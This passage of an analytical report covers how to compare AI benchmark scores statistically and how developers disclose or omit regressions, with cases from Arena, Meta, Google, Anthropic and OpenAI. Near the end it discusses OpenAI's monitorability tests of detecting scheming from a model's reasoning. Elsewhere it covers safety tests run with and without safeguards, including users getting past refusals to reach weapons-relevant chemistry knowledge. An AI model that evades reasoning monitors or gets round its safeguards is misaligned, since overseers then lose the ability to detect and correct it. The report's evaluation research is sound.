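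The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of its questions wrong. Miller found that allowing for this roughly tripled the standard error, which makes DROP about as informative as 1,000 unrelated questions. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for such calculations, says that most of the literature reports scores with no error bar.

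### Comparing answers question by question

Much of the noise disappears if the developer runs both models on the same n questions and compares their answers one by one. Both models then face the same mix of easy and hard questions, so an unusually hard set can't lower only one model's score. Let L be the number of questions that went from right to wrong, and G the number that went from wrong to right. The score changes by (G − L)/n, with a standard error of roughly √(G + L)/n.

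Suppose Heron 1 gets 800 of 1,000 questions right and Heron 2 gets 780. Calculated from the totals alone, the standard error of the difference is 1.8 points, so a two-point fall looks unremarkable. But if Heron 2 missed 40 questions that Heron 1 got right, and got right 20 that Heron 1 missed, the standard error is √60/1,000, or 0.8 points. The fall is then 2.6 times the standard error, which is hard to put down to chance. If those counts were 160 and 140, the standard error would be 1.7 points and the same fall could easily be noise. The published percentages would be identical in both cases, which is a good reason to publish the answers to individual questions.

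Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured how much pairing helps in practice across more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many benchmarks the standard error of a paired difference was about the same as that of a single model's score. On the 200-question benchmark, this would lower the threshold from 7.8 points to about 5.5.

Repeated runs can further lower the score difference needed to tell two models apart. Wang separates prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently each time, from data noise, which comes from the benchmark's particular choice of questions. In paired comparisons the prediction noise was typically larger, and averaging over several runs reduces it. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, two models that score around 50% need to differ by 11 points in an ordinary comparison. Pairing reduces this to 8 points,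 and combining pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4.

Averaging over reruns can't reduce data noise. With enough reruns, the developer can establish whether Heron 2 scores lower on these particular 164 problems, but not whether it has become worse at coding, because the result might have been different on another 164 problems.

Question-level results can also reveal changes that don't show in the average. If Heron 2 loses 100 questions and gains 100 others, both models score 80%, but Heron 2 is worse for a user who depended on the lost 100. The losses may be concentrated in one subject. If Heron 2 is 5 points better at mathematics and 5 points worse at law, a benchmark with 60% mathematics questions and 40% law questions will show a one-point gain, and one with the opposite mix will show a one-point fall. Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical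 Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, give a similar example in which a benchmark's make-up changes which model scores higher. They want evaluators to define exactly what they are estimating, as researchers do in clinical trials, including the population of tasks and how they combine the scores.

Some turnover is chance, though. Suppose Heron 1 always gets 700 questions right and 100 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the other 200. It will average 80%, but between two runs about 50 questions will go from right to wrong and another 50 from wrong to right. Finding 50 questions that Heron 1 got right and Heron 2 got wrong is therefore not enough to show that Heron 2 "forgot" anything. The developer should run the old model twice, measure the turnover between those runs and look for turnover beyond it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes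 a similar check, comparing two samples from one unchanged model to see whether the method detects a difference where none exists.

### False alarms

Developers have a legitimate worry about publishing every result, because some will look like regressions by chance. Suppose Heron 2's developer tests 40 categories of safety, the model's safety hasn't changed in any of them, and the developer flags any fall so large that chance would produce it only 2.5% of the time. It should expect 40 × 0.025 = 1 false regression. If the categories are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.975⁴⁰, or 64%. A critic who picks the worst of the 40 results for a headline is exploiting the same selection effect as a developer who publishes only the best eight.

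False regressions become much more common when standard errors are underestimated. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If the reported errors are half their correct size, an alarm meant to go off by chance 2.5% of the time will do so about 16% of the time, producing six or seven false regressions on average across the 40 categories.

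The standard correction is to divide the 2.5% by the number of tests, which means that a fall must reach 3.2 standard errors instead of 1.96. But this hides real harm along with the noise. In a category with 200 prompts, where the old model responds acceptably to 95%, the correction raises the smallest detectable fall from 4.3 points to 7.0, even without pairing errors or other complications. That seems a bad tradeoff for safety tests. It would be better to keep the 1.96 threshold and rerun any flagged category with fresh prompts. A false alarm has only a 2.5% chance of recurring, while a large real fall will probably show up again. The developer should publish both runs, since otherwise it could keep rerunning the test until the regression disappeared.

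### Setting a margin in advance

A conventional significance test starts from the assumption that nothing has changed. This favours a developer with a small, noisy test, because it will rarely produce enough evidence to overturn that assumption. A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the new model is worse by at least a margin Δ, fixed in advance, and the developer has to produce evidence against that. The new model passes if

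d − 1.96 × SE > −Δ

where d is the new score minus the old one and SE is the standard error of that difference. The left-hand side is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change. A model whose true score has fallen by Δ or more has at most about a 2.5% chance of passing.

Suppose the developer sets a margin of 2 points on a 1,000-question benchmark. Heron 1 gets 800 questions right. Heron 2 gets 795, missing 28 that Heron 1 got right and answering 23 that Heron 1 missed. The change is −0.5 points, with a standard error of √51/1,000, or 0.7 points. The lower limit is −0.5 − 1.4 = −1.9 points, just above −2, so Heron 2 passes.

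If the developer had compared only the totals, the standard error would have been 1.8 points and the lower limit −4.0, and Heron 2 would have failed. It would also have failed with 200 questions and the same proportions of losses and gains, because the lower limit would have been −3.6. Failing means that the developer hasn't ruled out a meaningful regression, but it doesn't prove that there was one. To rule one out, the developer would need a larger or more careful test. The whole interval would have to lie below −2 to show that the fall exceeded the margin. An interval from −1.5 to −0.3 would show a real fall that the developer had decided in advance to tolerate, and users should still hear about it.

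A developer who sees a lower limit of −1.9 before choosing the margin can set it at 2 and pass. Five successive releases that each lose 1.5 points could also all pass, leaving users 7.5 points worse off, so the developer should also compare each release with a fixed older model. Requiring a pass in all 40 safety categories isn't sensible unless the tests are very large. If an unchanged model has an independent 80% chance of passing each category, it will pass all 40 about once in 7,500 attempts. Reporting the interval for each category avoids this problem.

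*A Calibrated Instrument* comes close to this approach in AI evaluation. It adapts equivalence tests, which apply a margin in both directions, from earlier work by Kaplan that fixed the bounds in advance.

### Choosing the best of 27 models

A developer can also keep the benchmark the same and choose which model's score to report. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this on Chatbot Arena, where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry formula, under which a model of strength a beats one of strength b with probability a/(a + b). On the site's scale, a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of the time. The calculation assumes that each rating is an unbiased estimate, which is false if a developer submits many variants and reveals only the highest-rated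 one.

Singh and colleagues combined several sources covering 2 million contests and 243 models. To find unreleased variants, they collected contests between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 variants to Meta, all tested shortly before it released Llama 4, 10 to Google, and none to academic laboratories. Another 16 on the site's image-understanding leaderboard brought Meta's total to 43. These counts are approximate because models sometimes misidentify their makers. A different three months might also have put another company at the top. The paper discloses that many of its authors worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

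The size of the resulting bias is much less certain than the number of variants. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports in its summary of findings that testing 10 variants in a simulation adds about 100 points to the best score, but reports in its detailed account that testing 20 adds about 50. These figures conflict, because testing more variants should add more points. In a small live experiment, the team submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

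The leaderboard's operators rejected much of this. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the simulated boost depends on the researchers' arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. LMArena estimates that testing 50 variants adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the bias fades as new votes arrive. It also notes that the identical copies' scores had overlapping confidence intervals, and that a policy public since March 2024 allowed any developer to test variants.

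The operators are more convincing about the size of the bias. The identical copies' scores had 95% intervals of roughly 20 points either way, which implies standard errors of about 10 points. With errors of that size, the best score among 27 equally good models would be about 20 points too high on average. That could move a model up several places on a crowded leaderboard, but it is far less than 100 points. The overlapping intervals don't refute the complaint about selection, however, because a developer who may publish the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise.

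If the variants really differ, the winner may deserve its higher score. LMArena argues that helping developers find their best model is a benefit, which is reasonable as long as the public gets the model that earned the score. With Llama 4, the public got a different one. Meta's launch announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, advertised "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417" for Llama 4 Maverick. According to the news site The Decoder, that version ranked second, or fifth after an adjustment for the length and formatting of its answers, while the version people could download ranked 32nd. In a statement that Willison also quoted, LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the experimental model to please human voters. The score was true and Meta had labelled the version "experimental", but many readers would have assumed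 the score belonged to the model they were getting.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. This can inflate a table even when no benchmark is left out. If five variants are equally good and their scores on each benchmark vary independently with a standard deviation of 3 points, reporting the best score on each benchmark overstates any single variant by about 3.5 points on average, even though each number is a real result.

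The leaderboard, now called Arena, changed its rules. In May 2025, it said that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until the released model had received 2,000 new votes (LMArena, 2025). It also promised a public list of retired models. That September, it extended the warning, now labelled "preliminary", to any model first tested anonymously (Arena, *Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026). By April 2026, a developer who wanted a score before the public release had to confirm in writing that the released model would be identical to the tested one (Arena, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, 2026). That rule directly addresses the Llama 4 problem, and the new votes should gradually remove the bias from lucky scores.

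Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish the results of every variant, forbid withdrawals and limit how many variants a developer could test, suggesting three at a time. As of October 2026, Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several variants anonymously, see the results privately and withdraw an unreleased model. Once Arena begins testing a public model, it won't stop the test or suppress the result. The policy sets no fixed limit on the number of variants and doesn't require anyone to disclose how many were tested, so a reader who sees a new model at the top still can't tell whether its developer tried one variant or 27. Arena also has a commercial interest in these arrangements. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that Arena's paid evaluation service has reached $100 million in annualised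 revenue.

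## What do developers report at a release, and what do they leave out?

Publishing the best eight of 20 results can make a model that hasn't improved look better on every benchmark shown. Outsiders can't check directly how often this happens, because developers rarely publish a full list of the tests they ran. Several teams have instead surveyed large numbers of releases to see which benchmark scores are public and who reports them.

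### Launch announcements

Baack and colleagues read the announcements for 139 releases in 2025 from 11 developers, seven Western and four Chinese, which they chose for their standing on Chatbot Arena and in Stanford's AI Index. They recorded by hand every benchmark mentioned and merged variant names for the same test. The resulting dataset, Benchmarking-Cultures-25, contains 231 benchmarks from 112 of the releases. The other 27 announcements mentioned no benchmarks.

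Most of the 231 benchmarks (146, or 63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. The most common was AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, which appeared in 46.8% of the releases analysed. The tenth most common appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%.

To see a regression, readers need scores for the old and new models on the same benchmark. If Heron 2's announcement includes a benchmark that Heron 1's didn't, and gives no score for Heron 1, readers can't compare the two models on it. If the developer adds a score for Heron 1, they can make that comparison. But if Heron 3's announcement then drops the benchmark, they can't see whether Heron 3 kept Heron 2's gain.

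But the 38.5% is not an estimate of how many regressions developers hide. The dataset covers a single year, so a benchmark that appeared once in December 2025 may have appeared again in January. It also includes image, audio and video models, and a developer has no reason to report a video benchmark for a text model. About 28% of the benchmarks came out in 2025, often too late to be reported at the predecessor's launch. Most importantly, Baack and colleagues left out model cards and technical papers because they were studying how developers advertise models to the public, so a benchmark missing from later announcements may still be in the model card.

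Even when a developer keeps reporting a benchmark, readers may have trouble finding it. LiveCodeBench is a coding test, but only 53.7% of the releases that used it presented it as one. DeepSeek and Mistral have listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". The coding sections of two announcements may therefore cover different tests. Developers also helped make 36 of the benchmarks they used on their own models. If a developer stops reporting one of those, outsiders may find it harder to supply the missing score.

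None of the 231 benchmarks tested safety or bias, so a safety regression would not have appeared in any of these announcements, whatever the developer disclosed elsewhere.

### Cards and technical reports

Developers put most of their safety results in longer documents. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 sets of release documents, such as model cards, system cards and technical reports, and 248 sources published after release. They looked for seven subjects, including bias, privacy, sensitive content and environmental impact. Developers' own reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it had declined for bias and environmental impact. Outside researchers covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly.

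The team also interviewed developers, who gave such disclosures low priority unless they helped sell the product or comply with a rule. This low priority could easily produce the same gaps as concealment would. A company that reports bias only when a customer asks may report it for one release and not the next, without learning whether the new model got worse.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) checked 100 Hugging Face model cards from smaller developers and found evaluation metrics in over 90% of them. Only about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how the model arrives at its outputs. A card can pass this check with a single flattering score, so the 90% figure is weak evidence about selective reporting.

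Some developers say that they report only a selection of their results. Anthropic describes the Claude Sonnet 5.5 entry in its *Transparency Hub* as a summary of key safety evaluations, says it ran others, and refers readers to the system card for its complete publicly reported results. The phrase "publicly reported" still leaves open whether Anthropic has further results it hasn't published.

### Joining the scattered results

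A reader who wants every score for one model has to search announcements, cards, leaderboards and papers that use different names for the same things. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, describe a system that joins these sources into one record. It works in four steps:

1. Software collects test results from a community repository called Every Eval Ever, descriptions of benchmarks that a language model has drafted from papers and data pages, and basic facts about each model.
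2. It splits each entry into single results, each with one model, one benchmark and one metric.
3. It matches different names for the same model, benchmark or metric, while keeping version labels so that analysts can still separate snapshots.
4. It places each score on a path with five levels: benchmark family, composite index, benchmark, subset and metric. A claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 "on MATH", for example, turns out to refer to the advanced subset of a test called MATH-500, as reported by the firm Artificial Analysis.

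The third step is the least reliable. When the team checked samples of 200, the software had matched 98.3% of models correctly but only 77.4% of benchmarks. A wrong benchmark match can make two organisations appear to disagree when they actually ran different tests.

The system then computes four signals. Reproducibility shows whether the record includes the settings needed to rerun the test. Completeness is the share of 28 documentation fields that are filled in. Provenance distinguishes the developer's own results from those of outsiders. Comparability flags cases where scores for the same model and metric differ by more than 5% between setups or organisations.

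In June 2026 the record held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. The main findings use several different denominators:

| Finding | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| At least one setting needed for a rerun is missing | 96.5% | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric |
| Only one party reports a result | 98.2% | 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark |
| Organisations' scores differ by more than 5% | 51.9% | 181 groups of scores from several organisations |
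| Documentation fields filled in (median) | 10.7% | 28 fields for each of 635 benchmarks |

The settings most often missing were the limit on output length and the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average. Without the settings, a reader who sees a lower score can't tell whether the model or the harness changed. But an empty field only means that the setting isn't in the database, since the developer may have published it somewhere the software didn't look.

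The second figure, 98.2%, shows how rarely anyone cross-checks a score. It is weak evidence of what developers leave out, because the one party reporting a score is usually not the developer. By November 2026 the project's website, EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards*, covered 134,652 combinations, of which 92% came from third parties and 8% from developers.

The 10.7% median is even less informative about developers, because it mostly reflects descriptions missing from the database. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a drafted description. In GPT-5's record, benchmarks with one were 93% complete, and the rest were 11% complete.

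The disagreements between organisations deserve more attention, though 181 groups is a small and probably unrepresentative sample. The 5% threshold ignores sampling error, and on a test with 200 questions a gap of that size can easily be noise. Some gaps are much larger, such as on MATH-500, where three organisations' scores for GPT-5 ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. If a developer took the low figure for an old model and the high one for its successor, readers would see a gain of 14 points even if the two models were equally good. In the largest gap, Hugging Face scored Llama 3.2 at 20.9% on a general-knowledge test and another organisation scored it at 61.8%, but Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, and they may have tested different ones.

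The website's recent figures are lower, with 78% of combinations missing at least one setup item and 21% of comparisons between organisations flagged. The collection has grown and its categories have changed since June, so the drop doesn't show that developers have become more open.

### Published scores mostly hold up

The best available check suggests that missing settings do not mean developers' scores are false. Epoch AI took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the published GPQA Diamond score with the score from its own standardised runs.

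| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Difference (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
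| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Epoch AI divided each difference by the standard error of its own score. For GPT-5 that gives 1.2 / 2.2, or 0.55, far short of the 1.96 needed for significance. None of the eight differences came close, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. Six of the eight published scores were higher than Epoch AI's, but the average difference was only 0.7 points, which chance could easily produce. The test would usually miss an overstatement of less than 4 to 6 points in a single model, and it covers only one benchmark and one model per developer.

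Llama 4 Maverick is an interesting case. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) treats Yann LeCun's admission about Meta's Llama 4 results as a warning sign that companies bend benchmarks to their own ends. Yet Meta's GPQA Diamond score for Maverick was within one standard error of Epoch AI's. (*The Benchmark Trap* also criticises Epoch AI itself, for a deal with OpenAI over a mathematics benchmark.)

Epoch AI tested whether published scores match reruns. A developer could pass that test on every score it publishes and still leave out every benchmark on which its model got worse.

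If developers reported only their luckiest scores, reruns would come out lower on average, and Epoch AI found little sign of that on GPQA Diamond. But GPQA Diamond is a poor place to look for selective reporting, because it was the most popular benchmark among Western developers in 2025 and readers would notice if it were missing.

### Safety tests with the safeguards on

A developer can also publish one safety result but leave out another that readers need to interpret it. In early 2025, Bowen and colleagues reviewed leading developers' safety reporting to see whether the developers had tested for dangerous capabilities before adding safeguards, afterwards, or both. OpenAI's system card for o1 covered both in detail. Google tested Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards, and said that refusals had become more frequent but didn't give the rates. Anthropic tested only a "low-refusal" version of Claude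 3 and 3.5, and didn't say how often it still refused. Meta reported finding no meaningful help for malicious users in Llama 3.1 but didn't say which version it had tested. DeepSeek-V3's documentation had no safety evaluation at all.

To show why both results matter, Bowen and colleagues tested four models on chemistry knowledge relevant to weapons. They used about 400 multiple-choice questions mild enough that models rarely refuse them. They also had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe. GPT-4o complied with 50% of these requests, while o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with 10% to 15%. The models grouped differently on knowledge, where o1 and GPT-4o were 70% to 75% accurate, Claude 55% and Gemini 45%.

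If those results for Gemini and o1 had come from successive models by one developer, a card that reported only compliance would show no change. But anyone who got past the safeguards would have a model that was right more than 70% of the time instead of 45%. With only 39 requests, the compliance rates are rough, but the gap between GPT-4o and the others is too large to attribute to chance.

The main defence of testing only one version is that a developer needs only one good argument for safety. Refusals don't matter much if a model lacks dangerous knowledge, and its knowledge matters less if it refuses reliably. Bowen and colleagues reply that refusal tests on a harmless model show whether the safeguards will be ready for a more dangerous successor, and that testing a model without safeguards helps people prepare for when someone defeats them. They accept that building a version that never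 refuses creates a security risk, but think companies can manage it.

Practice has changed since the models in that review were released. Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet describes cybersecurity tests on both the production model and a version without refusals.

### A weak test of the old model

A developer's effort to get good scores from each model also affects the comparison. In a capability table, the new model's gain looks larger if the predecessor was tested poorly. In a test for dangerous capabilities, low scores are reassuring, so a developer has little incentive to find the harness that gets the highest scores from either model.

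The clearest dispute over what developers report concerns RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks from the evaluation organisation METR. A score of 0 matches the starting solution and 1 matches an expert's. Anthropic ran a modified version of four of the tasks and reported an average of 0.24 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a mild improvement on its predecessor that the system card describes as "within the noise". Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, gives the predecessor's score in Anthropic's runs as 0.21 and says METR had earlier obtained 0.51 from the same model on the same subset. That 0.30 difference is ten times the 0.03 difference between the two models in Anthropic's runs.

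The old model's score of 0.51 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0.24 come from different setups, so they don't show a regression. But if another setup can more than double the old model's score, a 0.03 gap under the weaker setup is poor evidence of which model is better or how capable the new one is.

Anthropic wrote that "internal infrastructural differences" meant its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, and that it hoped to reduce these differences in future. Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic should have printed METR's number and explained the gap. That is reasonable, since readers of the system card alone could not have known the gap was so large. In a related post, *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* (2025), Stein-Perlman concedes that METR's way of reporting results is complicated and that he hadn't investigated it.

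Scoring rules could account for some of the gap. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time, so counting the best of ten gives a far higher score than allowing a single attempt. Google DeepMind raised its score on one research test from about 0.15 to 0.72 by recalculating it to allow several attempts. The harness can matter even more. When other researchers reran Meta's cybersecurity tests and let the model use tools and reason step by step, the score on one test rose from 5% to 100%.

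Leading models have since become much better at RE-Bench. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which scores each attempt only as a success or failure, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 97%.

### Reasons for leaving results out

Security is the most common reason for withholding results about weapons. Anthropic says in its card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that it considers some thresholds and results for chemical, biological and nuclear risks too sensitive to publish, and that it gave its complete assessment to outside testing partners. It also leaves out the results of nuclear-risk tests by a US government agency. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) suggests that security worries may explain some of the gaps in developers' reports on chemical and biological tests.

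Developers also leave out results they consider irrelevant to the decision at hand. Anthropic had seven internal tests of AI research ability but reported "only a couple of examples" in the same card, on the grounds that the tests concerned a higher level of risk than the one it was trying to rule out. This omission is candid because readers know how many tests there were. A rule for choosing the examples would improve it further, since without one a developer could report only the most favorable results.

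Developers can also leave out that a test is saturated. Anthropic said in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card that the model had done so well on a set of biology questions that the test could no longer rule out danger. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic's report on Claude 4 used the same test but left out this warning and said only that the models were below the threshold. The score was public both times, but the later report didn't give readers the reason to discount it.

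### What a missing score can mean

*Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) shows that developers may omit a benchmark score for reasons other than a poor result. The developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, or on MATH-500, although Indian models have their strongest reported results on these benchmarks. Several leading models already score above 90% on MMLU, so their developers have probably stopped reporting it because the test is too easy. A survey that counted every missing score as a failure would rank the leading models below weaker ones whose developers still report these tests. According to the same paper, developers may also drop a benchmark because of cost or marketing strategy.

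EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers* treats an undisclosed detail as "a claim deliberately not made". This is a sensible rule for readers, since nobody should give a developer credit for a result it hasn't shown. But "deliberately" goes too far, because a detail can also be missing through oversight or because nobody ran the test.

Mistral had not reported a GPQA Diamond score for Mistral Large, the last model in Epoch AI's table, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed. It was the lowest of the eight scores, but a lower score was to be expected because the model dates from July 2024 and the other seven from 2025. Even with this figure, it is hard to tell whether Mistral left the score out because it was low.

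Researchers can also estimate missing scores from the ones they have. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is only 19% of the 6,802 possible combinations. They fitted the formula

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. With C estimated from a model's known results, the formula predicts its score on any other benchmark in the set. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, its predictions accounted on average for about 71% of the variation in the actual scores.

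A formula with one capability number per model is poorly suited to finding specific weaknesses, though. It predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified and too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash, because each model is better at some tasks than others. If Heron 2 is strong overall but has become worse at factual recall, the formula will still predict a good score on the missing recall test.

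## When a new model scored worse, what did its developer say?

Readers can only guess why a score is missing, but sometimes the developer publishes the lower score and explains it. Most of the documented cases became known that way, so they show how developers disclose regressions but not how often they hide them. Under CONSORT's rule for clinical trials, researchers may change their outcomes if they declare the change and say why. The same rule is a fair standard for judging these disclosures.

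### Google: Gemini 2.5 Flash

Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Flash, updated in June 2025, has safety results for both the April preview and the finished model. Each figure is the percentage-point change from Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Test | April preview | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Text safety violations | +4.1 | +8.7 |
| Image-to-text safety violations | +9.6 | +12.9 |
| Safety violations across several languages | −0.5 | +1.6 |
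| Instruction following (higher is better) | +30.1 | +33.5 |

The text-safety regression more than doubled between preview and release, and a slight improvement across languages became a slight regression. Google printed the regressions in red and kept the preview's figures next to the new ones, so readers could see that the results had got worse.

Google gave a second explanation besides the model's greater readiness to follow instructions. Its staff read the flagged responses and found that the losses were "overwhelmingly" either false positives or not egregious. The non-egregious ones mostly involved explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content in creative work such as historical fiction. Google doesn't say how many of the losses were errors by the automatic grader and how many were real but mild violations. It adds that evaluators outside the development team, using prompts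 hidden from that team, found safety similar to Gemini 2.0 Flash's, but it gives no numbers.

The card also leaves out the violation rates themselves. A rise of 8.7 points would be more than a fivefold increase if Gemini 2.0 Flash broke the text policies 2% of the time, but an increase of less than a third if it broke them 30% of the time. In the paragraph on known safety limitations, Google mentions only that the model's tone can be "preachy", although tone had improved and the safety scores had worsened.

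The card gives no explanation for one capability regression. On SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, the finished model scored 26.9%, against 29.7% for the preview and 29.9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. SimpleQA has 4,326 questions, so the three-point difference from Gemini 2.0 Flash is about three standard errors and hard to attribute to chance.

By CONSORT's standard, Google did reasonably well on safety, since it declared the regressions and gave reasons. It was less prompt with Gemini 2.5 Pro, publishing the model card about three weeks after it made the model available in late March 2025. Google still reports safety as a change from a predecessor, as in its 2026 card for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Readers can see each change but not the level the models have reached, and they can't reliably add the changes together because Google keeps revising the tests.

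### OpenAI: nine safety categories over four models

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than GPT-5 Thinking on harassment, hate, sexual content and emotional reliance, which means unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. These results came from the Production Benchmarks, sets of deliberately difficult conversations modelled on real use, which OpenAI had introduced because the older tests were becoming saturated. GPT-5.1 Thinking also did worse on a separate test of self-harm prompts that included images. OpenAI gave no cause for these regressions but said it was working on them.

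OpenAI ran the older models on the new tests too, so replacing the saturated tests did not hide anything here. It also compared GPT-5.1 Instant with the August and October versions of its predecessor, GPT-5 Instant. The new model beat the August version in every category but was slightly worse than the October version on sexual content, violent content, mental health and emotional reliance. If OpenAI had published only the August comparison, readers would have seen no regressions on these benchmarks.

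OpenAI kept using most of these categories, so readers can find out what became of the regressions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives the share of responses that broke no policy:

| Category | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 95.5% | 97.5% | 97.1% | 97.9% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 99.0% | 99.3% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
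| Harassment | 70.6% | 81.0% | 79.0% | 82.2% |
| Extremism | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 92.5% |
| Hate | 80.8% | 92.7% | 94.3% | 86.8% |
| Self-harm | 92.6% | 96.1% | 98.7% | 95.9% |
| Violence | 80.0% | 87.7% | 83.1% | 84.6% |
| Sexual content | 93.3% | 94.0% | 93.3% | 92.5% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 91.6% | 94.8% | 96.6% | 94.1% |

Harassment and hate scores improved by more than 10 points with GPT-5.2, while the sexual content score hardly changed. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, six of the nine scores fell. OpenAI says that GPT-5.5 performs "on par" with GPT-5.4 and that the regressions are not statistically significant for most categories. "Most" suggests that at least one regression is significant, but OpenAI doesn't say which.

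It doesn't give the number of prompts next to the scores either, so readers can't work out whether a difference could be chance. If the extremism test had 40 prompts, GPT-5.5 gave three unsafe responses and GPT-5.4 gave none, which could easily be chance. With 200 prompts, it would be 15 against none, which is almost certainly too large a difference to be chance.

OpenAI was more specific about gains. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published seven weeks earlier, highlighted statistically significant improvements on non-violent wrongdoing and self-harm. In the later table, these gains are 0.7 and 2.6 points, and GPT-5.5 lost 0.7 and 2.8 points in the same two categories. If the gains were significant, losses of about the same size on the same test should be too. However, OpenAI warns that it reruns older models and that their scores may shift slightly, so the original gains may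 have been larger.

OpenAI says in a footnote that it investigated the lower score on hate and found that it came from requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow. It left the 86.8% in the table, so readers can see both the score and the objection to it. But if the test included the same requests when GPT-5.4 scored 94.3%, the new model must have responded differently, or its responses must have been graded differently. A developer is also more likely to look for this sort of error after a fall than after a rise.

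OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update to the models in ChatGPT, is clearer about significance. The updated GPT-5.6 Sol scored worse than GPT-5.5 Instant, which it replaced, on gore and sexual content, and significantly worse on self-harm in long simulated conversations. OpenAI again gave no cause. It said that a separate safeguard stops graphic sexual content from reaching users, that under-18s get further protection from both gore and sexual content, and that live experiments had found no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm. It mentioned no extra safeguard against gore for adults.

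A month later, OpenAI reported in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the self-harm conversations. OpenAI's summary doesn't compare Astra with GPT-5.5 Instant, so it's unclear whether Astra regained what Sol had lost.

### Tests that OpenAI retired or rescored

A developer that drops a test soon after a bad result invites suspicion, even if it does so openly. OpenAI dropped two tests soon after GPT-5.4 Thinking scored substantially worse on both than GPT-5 Thinking. The tests measured monitorability, which is how well a second AI model can detect what a model is doing by reading its written reasoning.

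OpenAI reviewed the errors and largely blamed the tests. In the Anti-Scheming test, the monitor flagged any suspicious behaviour, but the grader counted only a particular kind, so the monitor lost marks for flagging the rest. In the Memory test, GPT-5.4's reasoning often used a planted hint and the monitor detected this, but the grader found no effect on the final answer and marked the monitor wrong. OpenAI said it would leave both tests out of future cards until it had fixed them.

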